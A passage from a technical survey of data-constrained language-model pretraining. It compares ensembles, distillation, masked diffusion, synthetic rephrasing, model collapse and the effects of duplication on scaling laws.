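The estimated saving depends as much on the baseline as on the asymptote. The standard recipe kept weight decay at 0.1, so the 5.17-fold saving includes the benefit of correcting that setting. Compared with a well-regularised single model of unlimited size, the ensembles' saving is about 2.3-fold.

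The team also expects the saving to persist on larger corpora. For all three methods, the fitted loss falls with data at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, towards similar floors of 1.89 to 1.96. If the exponents and floors are equal, the ratio between the amounts of data the methods need to reach the same loss stays constant. But the team fitted each curve to four corpora, the largest of only 1.6 billion tokens, so the prediction is reasonable for a corpus of a few billion tokens and speculative for one of several trillion.

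### Distilling an ensemble into a small model

An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one. Distillation can remove most of that cost by training a small model, the student, to imitate a better one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Train the teacher on the 200 million real tokens.
2. Have it generate new text without any prompt.
3. Train a new student from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text.

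The teacher was the ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32. A single 300-million-parameter student reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly on the corpus. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters, and its loss was also below the asymptote for a single model trained without distillation.

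The student takes less computation to run but far more to train. It made 16 passes over the real text and processed nine generated tokens for every real one, for a total of about 33 billion tokens, equivalent to 160 passes over the corpus. That total excludes the computation used to train eight teachers and generate 10 billion tokens.

A student can even improve on a teacher of its own size. A single 300-million-parameter teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.43. The generated text cannot contain facts missing from the original 200 million tokens, so the student must have made better use of those tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what a newly initialised model learns on its own. The generated text also seems to provide some of the regularisation, since the best weight decay for the students was back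 at 0.1.

The student still needed real text. When trained only on generated text, it reached a loss of 4.07, much worse than its teacher's. With the same total number of tokens, half of them real, its loss was 3.44.

### Learning by filling in hidden tokens

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the exercise that the model performs on it. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so every pass sets the same exercises. A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens:

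1. For each sequence, choose a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability r.
3. Have the model predict the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, on both sides.
4. Divide the summed loss by r, because a low masking rate leaves fewer tokens to predict.

The model generates text by starting with a fully masked sequence and filling it in over several steps. In training, each pass masks different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task each time it sees the same document.

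In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens from C4. The models had up to 2.5 billion parameters and were trained for up to 800 passes over the data. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

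The team fitted the effective-data law from Muennighoff and colleagues to both diffusion models and ordinary models. R*, which sets how slowly repeated text loses its value, was about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary ones. The diffusion value is usually compared with the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found, but by either comparison diffusion models gained from repetition for much longer. In the fitted law for diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes.

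Diffusion models need a lot of computation before this advantage appears. At the size and training length best for a single pass, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65, against 7.07 for the ordinary model. The computation diffusion needs to match the ordinary model's loss grows as U^2.17, so doubling the corpus multiplies it by about 4.5. The fitted formula gives about 5 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens and 1.6 × 10^21 for 500 million. Extrapolated to 10 billion tokens, it gives about 10^24, more than was used to train Chinchilla.

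Ni and colleagues (2025) also reported that diffusion models did better than ordinary ones on repeated data. Both teams used the usual weight decay of 0.1 throughout, which is far too low for ordinary models trained on repeated data.

### What causes the diffusion advantage

Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. To test this, they trained ordinary models on the same text in several fixed random orders as well as from left to right. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 orders it approached the diffusion model's loss. Hiding input tokens from an ordinary model, or dropping some of its attention connections at random, did not help.

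By contrast, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found evidence that masking tokens matters more than the order of prediction. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One model received randomly masked text but predicted the next token from left to right. Its held-out loss and task scores were nearly identical to those of a full diffusion model.

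| Training method | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 46.8 |
| Next-token training on masked text | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token training, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Next-token training, 10 percent dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Ordinary regularisation (raising weight decay or adding dropout) gave larger gains on the tasks than either form of masking and needed no change to the training objective.

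The length of training may explain part of the disagreement about masking. Gao and colleagues found that heavy masking raised the loss early in training but helped later. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested masking for only 50 passes. The two teams also hid tokens in different ways and used models of different sizes, so the cause is not settled.

In the most informative comparison, Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens, first with a weight decay of 0.1 and then with the much higher values they had tuned for ordinary models.

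| Method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion outperformed ordinary training at every size. Strong weight decay improved both methods and put ordinary training slightly ahead. Most of the earlier advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion with poorly regularised ordinary models.

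The small lead for ordinary training does not show that it is better. The table gives exact losses for ordinary models but upper bounds for diffusion models, whose true losses may be lower. Researchers report a bound because a diffusion model can fill in the same text in many different orders, which makes its exact probability impractical to calculate. Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and number of passes only for ordinary training and used published settings for diffusion. However, they reported the best loss from any pass for diffusion but only the final loss for ordinary models.

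The gap also narrowed from 0.11 at the smallest size to 0.02 at the largest, so diffusion might overtake ordinary training at larger, untested sizes. Ordinary training still needs much less computation, since its well-regularised models needed 16 or 32 passes over the data, compared with 500 or 800 for the diffusion runs.

Diffusion models can also overfit. With the usual weight decay, the 664-million-parameter diffusion model reached its lowest loss after 141 of its 500 passes. The R* of about 500 therefore applies to a particular training recipe and range of models, and other recipes or models may not benefit from hundreds of passes.

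### Masked text as an addition to ordinary training

If masking and weight decay restrain overfitting in different ways, using both should help more than either alone. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the ordinary loss:

Loss = loss on the original text + 0.4 × loss on a masked copy

The model predicts the next token in both cases. Each masked copy has a random share of its tokens hidden, from none to half. Each training step takes more computation because the model processes the text twice, but the finished model works like an ordinary one and needs no more computation to run.

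The extra term lowered the loss at every model size and with all five random seeds, in training that already used strong weight decay. The average reduction grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. With the same settings, the term also lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020 on a corpus of mostly computer code.

The team's explanation is that a large model can lower its training loss by memorising which token follows a particular, unusual passage. Hiding parts of the passage makes that shortcut unreliable and pushes the model towards patterns that also hold elsewhere. The gain grows with model size, which fits this explanation because larger models can memorise more. An analysis of individual tokens also supports it. Many of the largest improvements were on common words and punctuation that followed rare names, mixed scripts or garbled web text.

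Xu and colleagues estimate that the method is equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. They extrapolated the masked runs to unlimited model size and used their SoftQ law to find how much text ordinary training would need to match them. The measured gain on 100 million tokens, a loss reduction of 0.03, is equivalent to only roughly 9 percent more text, since doubling the text lowers the loss by about 0.23 at 1.4 billion parameters under the same law.

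The evidence from task performance is weak. The largest improvement was 10 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model's accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent and guessing would give 50. Most of the other changes were small.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun benchmark

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) compares such methods in an open contest. All entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text from FineWeb, with no limit on computation or time. The entry with the lowest held-out loss wins.

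In March 2026, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, trained on 100 million unique tokens and matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. The ensemble has 180 parameters per unique token, 3,600 times as many as under the Chinchilla rule.

A later method raised the cumulative gain in the same setting to about 12.9 times. It varies the learning rate and weight decay in opposite directions during training, so a few training runs yield many different models. It then trains each model partly to imitate the one before it and uses held-out text to decide how much weight each gets in the ensemble. It needed only about 56 passes over the data to match a strong ensemble trained for 256, so part of the enormous amount of computation that ensembles use is avoidable.

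Like the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues, these ratios depend on the baseline, so a developer who already uses strong weight decay should expect a smaller saving from adding an ensemble.

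## Rephrased and synthetic text

A developer can also use another language model, the generator, to turn a small corpus into a larger one. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Give the generator an original document with an instruction, such as to rewrite it as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers.
2. Repeat this with other styles, or with the same style and different random choices of words, to get several versions of each document.
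3. Train the target model on a blend of the originals and the new versions.

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early test on models with about 1.3 billion parameters, found larger gains from rephrasing text than from ordinary ways of altering it. Some developers instead give the generating model only a topic or a few keywords, and it writes textbook-style material based largely on what it learned in training.

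### Better presentation and borrowed knowledge

Rewritten text can help by presenting the same facts in a new form, which may make explicit what the source left implied, or by adding facts and patterns from the generator's own training data. Only the first gets more out of the developer's corpus. The second indirectly uses more data, often the trillions of tokens on which the generator was trained. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) points out that three recent scaling studies, including the one by Qin and colleagues, used generators stronger than the models they trained.

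The data company DatologyAI tried to separate the two effects in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on 14 benchmarks. Every run drew on only 10 billion tokens of web text, except the one with all fresh text.

| Second half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same 10 billion tokens again | 45.5 |
| 10 billion fresh tokens | 46.2 |
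| Continuations written by an 8-billion-parameter model | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the same text | 46.7 |
| Rephrased versions of the same text | 49.2 |

The continuations seem to be as useful as fresh text, but DatologyAI acknowledges that the generator may have added knowledge from its much larger training corpus. The summaries are better evidence that presentation matters, since a summary should add few facts. The large gain from rephrasing is harder to interpret, because some of the new text may have resembled the benchmark questions.

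A generator with no outside training data gives a cleaner test of synthetic text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to learn how documents in a corpus relate to one another, then used it to write new documents from existing ones. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with these documents, on up to 1 trillion tokens in total, consistently did better than one trained on repeated text with the same computation, and achieved a significant fraction of the gain from having 20 times as much unique text. That gain comes from better use of the same corpus, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) stresses.

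### Paraphrasing compared with repetition

Qin and colleagues fitted their token-value law to paraphrased text as well as repeated text. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to write up to 16 versions of each document. They chose the format of each version at random from questions, frequently asked questions, tables and mathematics problems, and used an encyclopedia style where mathematics did not apply. They trained the target models for one pass over the originals and paraphrases together.

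The law again has a ceiling, R*, the most that the added text can be worth as a multiple of the original corpus. For paraphrasing, the fitted constants are 30.50 for the logarithm of K, −1.52 for ρ and −1.30 for σ. The ceiling therefore falls much faster with scale than it does for repetition. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the constants give:

| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
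|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 190 million | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Qin and colleagues estimate that repetition becomes better than paraphrasing at about 94 million parameters. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, paraphrasing was clearly better below about 50 million parameters and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million.

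Their practical advice goes beyond this evidence. They recommend paraphrasing for models of up to 600 million parameters when there are fewer than 20 unique tokens per parameter. But at 600 million parameters, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap when text is scarce, and repetition clearly does better beyond about 8 tokens per parameter. Their claim that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation to nearly 12 times the size of their largest model.

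The fitted ceilings also imply something impossible. For a model with 100 million parameters, endless paraphrasing would make 1 billion unique tokens worth 22 billion, but 2 billion unique tokens worth only 17 billion. Extra original text cannot make the best result worse, because the developer could ignore it. With 16 paraphrased tokens for each original one, the value rises with the amount of original text, as it should, from 12 billion to 15 billion. The ceilings are therefore less trustworthy than the law's predictions within the tested range.

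The comparison also leaves out the computation used to generate the paraphrases. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters uses about 3.4 billion operations to write a token, before counting the work of reading the source. Training a 100-million-parameter model on that token takes only 0.6 billion. Paraphrasing therefore adds a lot of computation relative to training for the small models it helps most, unless the developer reuses the text for many models.

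### Was the generator too weak?

Most of the evidence suggests that the poor results at larger sizes have some cause other than a weak generator. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared generators from six model families and got the best results from the same SmolLM2 model. They also varied generator size within the Gemma 3 family. A target model with 6.2 billion parameters scored 14.4 on their benchmark average with text from a 270-million-parameter generator, 16.9 with a 1-billion one and 16.7 with a 27-billion one.

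Other teams found that a somewhat larger generator helped. In *BeyondWeb*, increasing the generator from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and increasing it to 8 billion added another 0.4. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, got lower losses with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion one, but no further improvement at 70 billion. A stronger generator might therefore move the crossover that Qin and colleagues found, but probably would not remove it.

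The blend is a more likely cause. With 16 paraphrased tokens per original token, original text makes up only 6 percent of the training text, and the target model processes it once. The styles may matter too. Niklaus and colleagues found that tables, tutorials and similar formats improved reading comprehension but lowered scores on tasks that require a plausible continuation of ordinary text. Qin and colleagues measured loss on a general corpus, which depends on that kind of prediction. They did not test a stronger generator or combine paraphrasing with repetition.

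### Results at larger scale

Larger studies report substantial gains, but most compare a blend containing rewritten text with ordinary web text that is still plentiful, so they don't test whether rewriting helps when data is limited.

| Study | Target models | Training tokens | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion parameters | up to 200 billion | Unfiltered web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
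| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion | 1 trillion | RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus | 6.7 points |
| *BeyondWeb* | 3 billion and 8 billion | 180 billion | RedPajama | 7.3 and 7.1 points |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | DCLM, a more heavily filtered web corpus | 3.4 points |

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate the synthetic text in the main experiments. The best share of encyclopedia-style text was about 30 percent at every scale they tested. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50 percent towards 30 as models and datasets grew. The best share of textbook-style text was much smaller, often under 5 percent in the smaller runs. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and a high share of it harmed larger models more.

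The claimed speed-up of 5 to 10 times applies to blends that are one-third rephrased text at larger data budgets. The loss curve is flat there, which makes the speed-up look large. The baseline was also unfiltered, so rewriting did some of what filtering normally does, and the speed-up should be smaller for a developer with a clean corpus.

The *BeyondWeb* figures call for similar caution, because DatologyAI sells data curation and has an interest in the result. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 percent synthetic text and 60 percent RedPajama, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match what the RedPajama baseline reached with 180 billion, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The synthetic text was made from selected DCLM documents, so the gain includes the benefit of better source material. Against a stronger baseline, Nvidia's synthetic corpus, the speed-up was 2.7-fold and the gain was 2.6 points.

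Niklaus and colleagues used a better web baseline and got their best results with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, whereas Kang and colleagues found 30 percent was best. Part of this difference is probably due to the choice of test, since Kang and colleagues measured loss and Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points, which adds about 1.6 points to an average over 12 tests.

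Rewriting can also enlarge the usable corpus by recovering text that a filter would discard. In the same experiments, a blend of high-quality text and rewritten low-quality text scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for high-quality text alone. The compute required is manageable with a small generator. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

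### Several versions of each document

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a developer with little text. The researchers reused the setup from their earlier work on unlimited computation, with 200 million real tokens and a 300-million-parameter model, and tuned weight decay and the number of passes for the baseline too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in an encyclopedia style.

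The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and had nearly levelled off by 32 versions. The team estimates that this matches having 1.48 times as much real text. The generator wrote about 3.7 billion tokens to match the effect of roughly 96 million more real tokens, so each generated token helped about a fortieth as much as a new real one.

The best blend drew three quarters of its tokens from the synthetic text and made 16 passes over the real text, so paraphrasing and repetition worked well together. A high synthetic share makes sense here because the alternative was to repeat the real text even more, whereas Kang and colleagues could have used fresh text.

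The team then combined the versions of each document into one long training document, a "megadoc", in two ways:

- Stitching joins all the rewrites end to end and puts the original last. This raised the data equivalent to 1.64 times.
- Latent thoughts splits the original into pieces and inserts the generator's explanation of how each piece leads to the next. This raised it to 1.80 times.

Megadocs helped mainly by delaying overfitting, which allowed about five times as many training steps. With the settings that were best for simple rephrasing, megadocs gave only a small, constant improvement.

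The gains were larger by at least 0.06 when the target model had 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger target model does not necessarily benefit less from a given generator. This does not refute the 7-billion-parameter limit proposed by Qin and colleagues, because the corpus stayed at 200 million tokens, and their law also favours paraphrasing when text is that scarce.

It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from the Llama model's own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting lowered the estimated loss limit of an ensemble by at least 0.12, while text from a model trained on the same 200 million tokens did not lower it. They conclude that rewriting offers a different kind of benefit, but the Llama model's outside knowledge would produce the same pattern.

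They also describe an experiment in which the same 8-billion-parameter model was both generator and target. Further training on repeated copies of 1.3 million tokens of articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5 percent, while training on its own rewrites improved it by 16.6 percent. No stronger teacher was involved, but the model had already learned to rewrite well in its original training. A model trained on only 200 million tokens would lack that ability.

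*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger gain from a method that adapts the generated text to the target model. For a model with 400 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens, the method yielded up to 5.2 times the effective data of simple repetition and 3.0 times that of an earlier rephrasing method. But *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* found that the gains from adding synthetic text faded near 300 billion synthetic tokens on mathematics.

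### Model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. The basic cause is sampling. If a phrase occurs in one document per million, a sample of a million documents has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies will never generate the phrase, and later generations cannot recover it. Rare material disappears first, and errors in common material accumulate.

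Whether collapse happens depends on what each generation trains on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses bell-shaped data in which synthetic samples completely replace the real ones. After T generations, the expected distance from the true distribution is at least 1 − e^(−cT²). Since c is smaller for larger samples, larger samples delay collapse but do not prevent it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the error stays bounded if every generation includes some fixed share of real data, however small.

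Real data helps prevent model collapse because it still contains rare cases and does not inherit the previous model's errors. It can also help indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source. Rephrasing for pre-training is close to this case because a fixed generator rewrites fixed human documents, and the target model's output does not return to the corpus.

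*Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the bounded-error proof, because a model's error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. The two results define collapse differently, and *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict.

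The pessimistic result comes from simplified regression models and small language experiments. Kang and colleagues found no such stall with rephrased text in much larger runs. But textbook-style text raised the loss in ways that resembled the theory's predictions, especially with small data budgets, perhaps because the generated documents were not each based on an original.

Mixing original web text with synthetic text helped even in a single generation. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, it raised the average score from 12.3 to 14.3 for tutorials and from 13.1 to 14.5 for frequently asked questions. Variety in the generated text also mattered. One generator followed its instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. Models trained on its text performed worse than those trained on text from SmolLM2, which followed instructions less reliably.

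These experiments cover only one round of generation, so they cannot rule out slower damage over several rounds. A developer who keeps the original documents and includes them in the blend in every round avoids the conditions under which collapse is most certain.

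## Diversity, duplicates and quality

Two corpora with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in how much a larger model gains from them. Suppose one corpus has 400 million distinct tokens and another has four copies of the same 100 million. Measurements by Xu and colleagues showed that a larger model gains much less from the second. Real corpora usually fall between these cases, with some exact copies, more near copies and many documents that cover the same material in different words. The count of unique tokens, U, normally excludes only the exact copies.

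### Ways to measure diversity

No single number captures how varied a corpus is. The common measures each leave something out:

| Measure | Method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and near duplicates | Match documents by their wording | Paraphrases and translations |
| Similarity of meaning | Convert each document into a list of numbers (an embedding) and find its nearest neighbour | Differences that the embedding model does not register |
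| Entropy | Measure how evenly a corpus uses its tokens | Word order and copies of whole documents |
| Compressibility | Divide the compressed size by the original size | The difference between rich text and random noise |
| Number of sources | Count websites, books or code projects | Overlap between sources and differences in their size |

Removing near duplicates by matching their wording can eliminate a lot of text. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 15 trillion English tokens from 96 web snapshots and had 3.7 trillion left after this step.

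A count of sources is more useful if it accounts for each source's share of the text. The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equal sources count as 10, but if one supplies 90 percent of the text and the other nine split the rest, the effective number is only about 1.2. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to distinct meanings instead of sources.

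### Compressibility and the gain from parameters

*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) was an early attempt to link diversity to scaling laws, using the file compression program gzip. Pandey generated artificial languages from grammars of increasing complexity. For each language, he trained models of six sizes, from about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100,000 to 100 million tokens and fitted a separate Chinchilla law. The token counts were the same for every language, so only the complexity of the text changed.

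The fitted exponents fell as the text became harder to compress. They also imply a different split of compute between model size and data:

| Compressed size ÷ original size | α (model size) | β (data) | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 2.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |

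With a fixed corpus, only the model-size term can shrink. Doubling the parameters cuts that term by about 52 percent for the simplest language in the table but only 32 percent for the most complex. The gain from a larger model therefore comes more slowly on complex text and lasts longer than on simple text, where it soon runs out. However, as text becomes more complex, adding text also becomes more valuable relative to adding parameters.

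Pandey checked whether vocabulary size could explain the result. The exponents still shifted when he kept the vocabulary at 300 tokens and changed only the grammar. They did not shift significantly when he changed the grammar and vocabulary but kept compressibility roughly constant.

The exponents themselves should not be applied to real text, because the models were trained for a single pass on artificial languages and the exponents vary far more than those fitted to web text. The measure also does not detect duplicate documents. Pandey compressed each sequence separately, so copying every document in a corpus ten times would leave its score unchanged.

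### Repeating a small part of the corpus

Web corpora contain some documents many times even after deduplication, and developers also deliberately repeat favoured sources such as Wikipedia. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic tested this partial repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and 10 percent came from a small subset repeated many times. For example, the subset could be 1 percent of the training tokens repeated 10 times, or 0.01 percent repeated 1,000 times.

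Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1 percent of the data was repeated about 100 times, which raised its loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating more text fewer times, or less text more times, did less harm.

Repetition also damaged models' ability to copy from earlier text far more than the overall loss indicated. The team tested copying by measuring how well models predicted a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3 percent of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, copying fell to the level of a model a third of the size, while the overall loss matched that of a model only about 13 percent smaller. The attention heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it also deteriorated.

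These results are hard to apply because the fixed budget of 100 billion tokens meant that the smallest models trained far longer for their size than the largest. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, therefore set training tokens in proportion to model size. They trained six models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated educational web corpus, again drawing 10 percent of the tokens from a repeated subset. Most models trained on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter.

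The peak appeared again. At its worst, repetition raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2 percent, depending on the model and the length of training. This looks minor, but loss falls so slowly with computation that even a small increase is expensive. To find the cost, the team took three steps:

1. Fit a curve to the loss of six runs without repetition, each with 20 tokens per parameter: L = 2.365 + 664,700/C^0.317, where C is the computation.
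2. Find the computation at which this curve reaches the loss of the repeated run.
3. Divide that amount by the computation the repeated run actually used.

For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repetition. The worst repetition raised the loss by about 0.08, to a level that a run without repetition would reach with 67 percent of the computation. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the run would have wasted closer to a tenth of its computation than a third, so they must also have interfered with learning from the other 90 percent of the tokens.

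The waste grew with model size, from 19 percent at 34 million parameters to 33 percent at 344 million. These figures are approximate because the curve has three constants but was fitted to only six points, and each setting was run only once. The training recipe also used very little weight decay, and more would probably reduce the damage, as it does when the whole corpus is repeated.

### Why the damage peaks in the middle

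Hernandez and colleagues suspected that repeating a subset does the most damage when the model can memorise it, but only by using much of its capacity. A tiny subset takes little capacity to memorise, however often it repeats, while a large subset repeated a few times is hard to memorise and still works much like fresh text. The evidence fits this explanation, since the damage peaked around the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

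Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, so it is not specific to language models. Their model predicts a number from m inputs, but other inputs that it is not given also affect that number and act as noise. This noise tends to average out across fresh examples, but it builds up across r copies of one example because it is the same in every copy.

Suppose there are T training examples, a tenth of them repeats, and the repeated subset still holds many more than m distinct examples. The team's formula for the error on new data then simplifies to:

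Extra error ≈ V × m × (0.9 + 0.1r)/T

V is the variance of the noise. With 100 copies of each repeated example, the extra error is about 11 times what it would be without repetition. As r keeps rising, the repeated subset shrinks until it has fewer examples than the model has weights (m), and the approximation fails. The model can then fit the whole subset with some of its weights and use the rest for the fresh examples, so the harm declines.

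This also suggests why larger models do worst with a larger subset and fewer repeats. In the language-model runs, the damage peaked at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. The fitted number of repeats at the peak is:

R_peak = 2.31 × 10^10/N^0.96

Extrapolating the formula gives about 50 repeats for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 for one with 10 billion. Beyond about 60 billion parameters, the result is less than one repeat, which is meaningless, so the formula is only a rough guide above the tested sizes. The trend still matters in practice, because a level of duplication that barely affects a small trial model may be close to the worst case for the full-sized one.

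Partial repetition does much less harm when the repeat count is low. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on web text, code and books, drawing part of each run's data from a subset that repeated up to 32 times. Every combination gave a higher loss than fresh text. In their fit, this increase in loss roughly doubles when the repeated share of the training tokens doubles, and grows about sixfold when exposures rise from two to eight. When half the tokens came from a subset used twice, the increase was at most 0.004 bits per byte for models of 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

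### Documents with the same meaning

Removing copies leaves documents that repeat the same content in other words. Kazdan and colleagues argue that such documents act more like duplicates as models improve. They tested this by comparing gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that training on a document would produce. If two documents produce gradients in the same direction, the model learns little from the second that it did not learn from the first.

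The team made several altered versions of each of 1,000 web documents: translations into Chinese, French and German, and copies with random words deleted, characters swapped or every other letter capitalised. They compared the gradient of each version with that of the original, using pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline. In small or weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features, so a translation could be no closer to its original than an unrelated English text was. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated texts were. Larger models also reached this stage after fewer training steps.

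A second experiment measured how similar documents become to their nearest neighbours as a corpus grows. The team computed embeddings for 192 million documents, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured the similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour. In smaller samples, the average gap between neighbours shrank as a power law. Above roughly 10 million documents, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, this faster decline began at about a tenth of that size. Large runs may therefore have two problems, since their models detect shared meaning better and their corpora contain more of it.

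The team combines these effects in a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n/[1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

Here n is the number of documents processed and K is the effective number of distinct meanings. ρ measures how far documents with the same meaning push the model in the same direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.1, a set of 100 million documents with 10 million distinct meanings counts as about 50 million independent documents. If a stronger model has a ρ of 0.5, the same set counts as about 17 million.

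K can be estimated from embeddings. In a sample of documents, let q be the share that have another document with the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues infer q from how much the average nearest-neighbour similarity exceeds its level in a corpus with practically no duplicates, and then calculate:

K ≈ (sample size − 1)/[−ln(1 − q)]

If 10 percent of a sample of 1 million documents have a match, K is about 9.5 million. The similarity of a match is 1 for exact copies, but for paraphrases and translations a developer has to calibrate it on known pairs, so the estimate depends on the choice of pairs and embedding model.

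### Forecasts from small models

Kazdan and colleagues also tested how limited diversity affects forecasts made from small training runs. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. When the pool was small, the small models still followed the usual scaling curve, but the larger models had increasingly higher losses than the curve predicted, so a forecast based only on the small models would have been too optimistic.

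The team corrects the forecast with a multiplier:

L = L_∞(C) × (1 + a × C^b/K^g)

L_∞(C) is the loss with practically unlimited distinct documents, and a, b and g are fitted constants. The corrected formula had an average error of 0.77 percent with the true pool size K and 0.90 percent with K estimated from embeddings. The correction requires L_∞(C), which a developer with limited text would have to estimate separately.

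These training runs used exact repeats to stand in for documents with similar meaning, which the team describes as a worst case. The runs also kept 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger drew ten times as many documents from the same pool. The rising penalty could therefore come entirely from ordinary repetition, without any change in how models respond to meaning. The gradient experiment supports the idea that paraphrases become more redundant, but the team did not measure how much paraphrases raise a large model's loss.

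The evidence from rephrased text is mixed. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases lose value in larger models, which fits the account. But Kim and colleagues got gains from rewritten documents, which shows that paraphrases are not equivalent to exact copies at the sizes tested so far.

### How repeats are arranged

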